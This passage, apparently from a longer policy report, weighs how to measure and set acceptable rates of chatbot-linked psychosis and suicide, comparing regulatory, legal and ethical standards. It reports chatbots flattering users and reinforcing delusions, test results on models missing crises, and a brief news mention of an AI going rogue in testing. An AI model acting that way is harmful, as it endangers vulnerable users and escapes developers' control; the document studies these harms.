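John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette (*What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, 2026) that he had expected a wave of patients when he began to read about "AI psychosis", but it never came. Au Yeung and colleagues favour surveillance but set out much of the sceptics' case. They point out that journalists hear the dramatic stories, that nobody has counted the heavy users who came to no harm, and that a delusion may be about a chatbot without being caused by it. No study has yet shown that chatbots have made psychosis or suicide more common in any population.

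How reassuring this is depends on how small an increase the sceptics would have noticed. Suppose a clinic normally sees 200 people a year with a first psychotic episode, and all of them use chatbots. That number varies by chance from year to year, so the clinic would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it were about 30%. If 30 in 100,000 people normally have a first episode each year, a 30% rise is nine extra cases per 100,000 users, or one in 11,000. With careful counting, the clinic would therefore probably detect a harm to one user in 10,000, but it would miss a harm to one in 20,000 about two times in three. It could miss either if nobody was counting.

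Vanderbilt's experience is compatible with this. Its clinicians began the study because they noticed more patients with delusions about AI. But 28 linked cases in over three years is less than one a month for an entire medical centre, so a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily have seen none.

National figures could rule out much smaller effects. In a country of 60 million people, about 18,000 would have a first psychotic episode each year. If half the population used chatbots, and chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 10,000 each year, cases would rise by 3,000, or 17%. A country with good records would probably notice that. But changes in drug use, access to care and record-keeping might easily move the total by 5%, or 900 cases, enough to hide a harm to one user in 33,000. Among a billion users, a harm that rare would affect 30,000 people a year.

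Suicide statistics set a stricter limit. The United States had about 49,000 suicides a year from 2022 to 2024. If chatbots had 100 million American users and caused one death a year per 10,000 of them, there would have been 10,000 more deaths a year, a rise of about 20%, which did not happen. But an unexplained rise of 2% would attract little attention, and that would be one death a year per 100,000 users, or 10,000 a year among a billion. The figures for 2025 and 2026 will be more informative, because many of the reported cases came after 2024. Any effect they show will be the deaths chatbots caused minus the deaths they prevented.

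Sceptics can reasonably reject the idea of an epidemic of new psychosis or suicide, but the available data cannot rule out tens of thousands of serious cases a year. The data are even less useful for detecting harm to people who were already ill and got worse, because relapses are common and most countries count them badly.

A better study would combine random assignment with health records. If a company gives a new version to a random group of users, illness can't influence who gets it, which rules out reverse causation. Suppose the old version's users have three first episodes of psychosis per 10,000 people a year, and the new version adds one more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 550,000 people in each group for a year. That would be difficult but possible in Denmark, which has about six million inhabitants and national health registers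 that cover nearly all of them. The company would have to keep each group on its assigned version all year, and users would have to agree to let researchers match their accounts to their health records. Researchers would need only the version each person used, from the company, and dates and diagnoses, from the health service, so nobody would have to read any conversations.

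## What failure rate is acceptable?

Even a perfect study only measures how often a product causes harm, and someone still has to decide whether the product may stay on the market at that rate. A chatbot with a billion users that causes one extra serious harm per 10,000 users a year would cause 100,000 extra harms a year. Regulators, doctors and courts judge risks like this in at least five ways, and the chatbot would meet some of their standards and fail others.

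### What a rate has to specify

"One in 10,000" means nothing until four things are settled: the event, the unit and period, the comparison, and who bears the risk.

Whether a model passes can depend entirely on how failure is defined. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Claude Sonnet 5 triggered at least one red flag in 46.7% of test conversations, but five or more in only 10%. A 20% limit would ban the model if one red flag counts as a failure, but permit it if failure requires five. Grok 4.3 recognized 85% of crises but triggered five or more red flags in 82.5% of its conversations, so it could meet a limit on missed crises while otherwise doing very badly.

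The same risk can look large or tiny depending on the unit and period used. One harm per 10,000 users a year is roughly one per 13 million messages at the 2025 rate of use, or about a one in 170 chance of harm for each user over sixty years if the risk stays the same. Comparisons with other industries can also mislead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The chatbot figure is 100,000 times as large, but the two can't be compared directly because one is per year and the other per hour, and one failure in the air can kill hundreds of people.

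Comparisons in relative terms can mislead. If the chatbot harms 100,000 people, it raises the rate of the outcome by 7% when 15 people in 10,000 would suffer it anyway, but doubles the rate when only one in 10,000 would. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

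Finally, an average can hide who is at risk, for example when all the excess harm falls on 1% of users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) accounts for this by rating how likely a reply is to harm a particular user. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest risk rating if the user has no income, though it might be harmless to someone with a good salary.

### A fixed ceiling

According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by the UK's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 1,000 for workers and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have it imposed on them in the wider interest of society. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

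Defenders of a ceiling think some risks are too high for anyone to bear, however much other people gain. The middle zone keeps the rule from being absurdly strict. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, as HSE points out, but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support.

If each harm in the example is a death, the average user's risk equals HSE's upper limit. But if all the deaths occur among 1% of users, the average risk in that group is a hundred times the limit. HSE avoids this problem when it advises on housing near chemical plants, because it calculates the risk to a hypothetical person at the site.

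The ceiling is also the same however many people are exposed. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, or fewer than 40 people. That was below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but HSE still acted, because negligent landlords were putting their tenants in danger. A chatbot with a billion users could kill 1,000 people a year at the broadly acceptable rate. HSE recognises that small individual risks can add up to a total that society won't accept. But its numerical limit for such cases covers only accidents that kill at least 50 people at once, so it doesn't cover deaths linked to chatbots, which happen one at a time.

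The duty to reduce risk grows with the number of users. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents a tenth of the deaths. With a billion users, it saves 10,000 lives at $5,000 each, and no regulator would call that cost grossly disproportionate. A company with 100,000 users would spend the same $50 million to save one life, and could reasonably refuse. Large developers would therefore have to do much more than small ones, even at the same rate of harm. The comparison also has to include what users lose, for example if the safeguard makes the chatbot refuse to talk about suicide with people it was helping.

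*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes this approach for the most advanced AI models as a way to handle risks whose possible severity has no upper bound. But a developer could not cite one in 10,000 as permission. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says that most British industries do much better. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that even safety engineers misuse the limits. They also cover only deaths, so a developer can't use them to decide how many psychiatric hospital stays would be too many.

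### Net benefit

Medicines regulators set no general limit on how often a drug may cause harm. Because every drug can have side effects, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the people meant to take it. The argument for this standard is that patients also suffer when a regulator keeps a useful drug from them.

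The FDA says it is likely to tolerate less risk when the recipients may be healthy or when safer treatments exist. One extra serious harm per 10,000 recipients was enough to end the use of the first American rotavirus vaccine, which doctors gave to healthy infants, though the same risk would hardly matter for a drug that cures a deadly cancer.

A general chatbot is hard to fit into this scheme because it has no stated purpose. The same product helps one person with a spreadsheet and talks to another about suicide. The first person gets a modest benefit and has many alternatives, while the second may have a lot to gain or lose.

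Besides approving a drug for everyone or banning it, the FDA can approve it only for a group in which the benefits outweigh the risks, require warnings, or favour a lower dose that works nearly as well. A chatbot developer could similarly switch off memory or shorten sessions for users who show signs of mania. If that prevented most of the 100,000 harms without making the chatbot much worse for anyone else, the unrestricted version would be hard to defend, even if its total benefits exceeded its total harms.

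### No worse than the user's alternative

A more lenient standard compares the chatbot with whatever the user would otherwise have had. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* cites an estimate that more than 70% of people with mental disorders get no professional treatment. Defenders argue that it makes no sense to hold a chatbot to a therapist's level if the user has no therapist, since a mediocre reply may be better than none.

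This is a serious argument, but the alternative differs from person to person. Someone without a therapist may still have a sister to call, and Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist.

In the example, the excess is relative to life without the chatbot, so the chatbot fails on this outcome by definition. It would pass if its users would otherwise turn to a competitor that causes two harms per 10,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

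### No worse than the previous version

European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. For chatbots, the natural comparison is with the previous version, which a developer can make with an ordinary A/B test. Defenders of the principle can point out that blocking a safer update leaves people on the more dangerous version. If the old version caused 1.2 harms per 10,000 users and the new one causes 1, releasing it spares 20,000 people a year.

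But the new version still harms 100,000 people, and a series of small increases can pass unnoticed. Suppose each update adds 0.1 harms per 10,000 users. If the background rate is 15 per 10,000, a developer comparing groups of ten million users would detect an increase that small only about one time in twelve. After ten updates, which would take two years at the pace OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the excess would have doubled.

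*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. A developer can limit the drift by also comparing each new version with the same older version for years, or with a fixed number.

### No cheaply preventable failure

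Negligence law has no acceptable rate at all. In a famous American case from 1947 about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Courts treat this as a guide and don't usually do the arithmetic. The idea behind it is that people should answer for harms they could have foreseen and prevented at reasonable cost, but not for bad luck.

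Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 harms occur because the chatbot reinforces delusions in long conversations, and a $100 million fix would prevent half of them. The fix would cost about $3,300 per harm prevented, so a developer that didn't make it would be negligent. If nobody could have foreseen the other 40,000 harms, the developer would not be negligent in causing them. A chatbot that harms 40,000 people a year could therefore pass this test while one that harms a single person fails it.

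A developer can avoid only some liability by not looking for problems, because the law also treats a harm as foreseeable if a reasonable company would have discovered it. After the tests published in 2025 and 2026, no developer could plausibly call reinforced delusions unforeseeable. But victims still have to show that the failure caused their own injury, which is very difficult in cases of psychosis or suicide.

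### Why severity changes the verdicts

| Standard | If each harm is a death | If each harm is a hospital stay with full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | At HSE's limit on average, far above it for high-risk users | HSE has no limit |
| Net benefit | Fails unless the benefits are enormous | May well pass |
| User's alternative | Fails against no chatbot, passes against a more harmful one | The same |
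| Previous version | Passes if the old version was at least as harmful | The same |
| Negligence | Fails if the developer skipped even an expensive precaution that would have saved many lives | Fails only if the developer skipped a cheaper one |

The two comparative standards also depend on severity, although the example doesn't show this because it has only one kind of harm. Suppose a new version cuts hospital stays from 1 to 0.5 per 10,000 users but causes one extra death per million. Among a billion users, there would be 50,000 fewer hospital stays and 1,000 more deaths. The new version is worse if a death counts for more than fifty hospital stays, and most people would say it does.

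*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI risk, makes this weighting explicit by defining risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period. If $p(\omega)$ is the probability of an outcome $\omega$ and $h(\omega)$ is its severity, the risk is

$$R = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,h(\omega).$$

The formula is useful for comparing versions, but the severities have to come from elsewhere, and a small harm to many people can count the same as a great harm to one.

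### Can benefits to many people justify harm to a few?

Suppose the chatbot saves each of its billion users ten minutes a week. That is 8.7 billion hours a year, or about ten years for each of the 100,000 people harmed. If each of them spends three months in hospital, the time saved is forty times the time lost. If each person instead dies fifty years early, the time saved is only a fifth of the time lost. Someone who only adds up time would accept the chatbot in the first case but would want much larger benefits in the second.

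Many philosophers reject this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks no number of viewers could justify making him wait, because we have to justify our actions to each person separately, and no viewer's loss would be comparable to his pain.

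Applied strictly, this view would forbid too much. Every road network causes deaths for the sake of other people's convenience, and few of us want to abolish roads. Philosophers such as Johann Frick therefore judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If a chatbot offers every user a real benefit and a one in 10,000 risk of harm, each of them may have good reason to accept, and then nobody can complain that it was offered. The usual reply is that the developer knows that about 100,000 people will be harmed, and their complaints are just as strong even though it doesn't know who they will be.

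Frick's approach seems right for risks that everyone shares fairly equally, but it offers chatbot developers a weaker justification than it offers road builders. If 1% of users bear the whole risk, they face a one in 100 chance of serious harm in return for the same ten minutes a week. They could reasonably refuse that trade, and the fact that it is good for the other 99% doesn't answer their objection.

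Saving lives matters more than saving minutes. Suppose the chatbot prevents 1,000 suicides and causes 1,000 others. Its excess risk is zero, and anyone who only adds up lives will be indifferent to it. Whether the people who died were wronged depends largely on whether the developer could have kept the benefit without the harm. If they died because the chatbot gave them instructions for suicide, the developer could have made it withhold those instructions and still comfort everyone else, so the lives saved don't excuse the deaths. But if the same warmth that keeps one lonely person alive makes another dependent, the developer faces a trade-off. Some of the changes tested with SIM-VAIL reduced one kind of harm but increased another, so at least some such trade-offs exist.

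### Consent, children and vulnerable users

HSE's limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public, partly because workers get something in return for the risk. Chatbot users also choose the product and benefit from it, which might seem to justify a looser limit.

Users' consent is weaker than it looks, though, because no developer has told them how likely the product is to harm them. Someone who signed up for help with spreadsheets didn't agree to two months of flattery about a supposed grand discovery. People developing a delusion also lose the judgment needed to withdraw their consent. Patients can often tell that a drug isn't working and stop taking it, but a person whose chatbot endorses a delusion may think the chatbot is working well.

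Children can't consent as adults can, and many of them use chatbots. *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, from the Virginia legislature, cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* argues that general-purpose chatbots pose distinct risks to young people and to anyone who is lonely or in distress. A stricter limit for these groups is easy to justify, but to apply it the developer has to know which users belong to them, and teenagers often give a false age.

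Excluding vulnerable users to protect them would be a mistake in many cases. A person with a history of psychosis may be at the highest risk from a chatbot and also have the fewest people to talk to. Excluding such people would lower the developer's measured harm rate but leave some of them worse off.

### How good is the evidence of benefit?

The argument from net benefit needs evidence that chatbots help people, and most of that evidence concerns products designed for therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, finds the evidence stronger for structured therapeutic chatbots than for companion chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that research has largely not examined how and why people seek emotional support from general-purpose chatbots. It also notes that people use self-directed mental health tools much less in real life than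 in trials.

Some of the most impressive results come from studies without a control group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot built for mental health. After ten weeks, their depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and their anxiety by 0.79. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway, and 57% of participants fell into a group that didn't respond. The study also has ties to Slingshot AI, a company that develops such chatbots. The randomised trial in Mexico by Angelucci and colleagues is much better evidence, and it found a smaller benefit of 0.3 standard deviations.

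Researchers are only beginning to address this in trials of general chatbots. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. With about 62 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, regular ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks.

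Nobody knows how many suicides general chatbots prevent or cause. The same 2026 review concludes that researchers have documented harms such as dependence in some groups but have not yet measured how much of this harm chatbots cause across whole populations. Until the benefits and harms are both measured, whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on who has the burden of proof. Drug companies have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it, but chatbot developers have not had to.

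### Is it acceptable to learn from harm after release?

OpenAI defends *iterative deployment*, releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that release also gives society time to adapt. In an earlier account of its first years offering language models to outside developers, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

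David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and criticized this approach in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), and he wants safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, his central argument is that the method inherently produces periodic failures, which grow larger as the systems become more powerful. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop an AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

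Robinson's main worry is the loss of control over very capable systems, where a single failure could be irreversible. The argument also applies to psychological harm, but with less force. Nobody can observe how a chatbot affects people's lives before people use it, so even a very careful developer will discover some harms only after users have been harmed. But the developer can control how many are harmed. With the sequential test described earlier, a developer could detect an excess of one in 10,000 after about 190 people had been harmed, whereas the same excess after a full release would harm 100,000 people in a year.

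That is a good defence of learning from release, but only if the developer measures harm, which OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 mostly didn't do. Airlines and nuclear operators also learned from their accidents, but they had compulsory reporting and independent investigation. Without anything similar, iterative deployment produces the failures Robinson predicts, and the developer learns much less from them than it could.

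### Has anyone published a limit for harm to users?

No developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical limit for harm to chatbot users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that AI companies mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities, such as how much it could help with a cyberattack. Passing such a threshold triggers safeguards, but the threshold does not limit how many people the model may harm.

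Even for catastrophic risks, the companies are vague about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one of them a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because it promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but didn't define the term. It notes that a company works with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down, and recommends stating a maximum probability and severity.

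Researchers have proposed numbers for other risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes an acceptable range of expected harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks and concludes that, for the most advanced models, expected harm is clearly below that range only if they are used internally. *CENTRY* suggests a "risk budget" that limits how much each part of an AI system may contribute to the total risk. Neither proposal sets a limit for psychological harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% standard comes closer, but it applies to replies in a test.

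Lawmakers have regulated chatbots without setting an acceptable failure rate. American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia report. California's SB 243 and the EU's AI Act require protocols or reports, but neither sets a maximum rate of harm to users.

One reason developers don't publish a limit is that it would sound like an admission. A developer that announced a limit of one serious harm per 100,000 users would be telling the public that it was prepared to accept serious harm to 10,000 people a year. HSE published its limits for deaths anyway, and Britain's factories and power stations continued to operate. A company that releases a chatbot without publishing a limit has also accepted some rate of harm, but nobody can check whether it is staying within that rate.

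### What a usable limit would state

A usable limit has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell when the developer has broken it. For example:

> Over twelve months, the new version may cause at most one additional first episode of psychosis per 10,000 adult users, compared with users assigned at random to a fixed reference version. The developer must show this with 95% confidence.

One in 10,000 is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for a product that people use mainly for convenience. The rest of the wording specifies the event, unit, period and comparison. Teenagers and people with a history of psychosis should have separate limits, because a low average rate could hide a high risk to them. Deaths also need a separate, much lower limit.

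The required confidence determines who has the burden of proof. An inconclusive study counts against the new version if the developer must show that the excess is below the limit, but in its favour if critics must show that the excess is above it. The possible results below are approximate and assume a background rate of three episodes per 10,000, about 370,000 people in each group, and one-sided 95% bounds.

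| Estimated excess per 10,000 | What the developer can conclude | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | The excess is below the limit | Continue the release |
| 0.3 to 1.8 | The study can't settle it | Stop expanding, add safeguards and collect more data |
| Above 1.8 | The excess is above the limit | Return users to the reference version |

The middle row matters most because a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to treat "no significant harm" as permission to go ahead. An estimate of 1.5 would be the best available guess, though not proof that the version broke the limit, and would mean 150,000 extra cases a year among a billion users. For a harm as severe as death, the developer should then return users to the reference version without waiting for proof.

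A year is also too long to wait for the first warning. The developer needs a second limit on something it can count within days, such as the number of replies that endorse a delusion, both per 100,000 replies and per user. Exceeding that limit should halt the release automatically, even if user satisfaction is rising. The yearly data on psychosis would then show whether the second limit was strict enough.

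Someone outside the product team should have the authority to enforce both limits. The developer should publish the limits and a deadline for each action before the release. A one-day deadline for withdrawing an update is realistic, since OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update.
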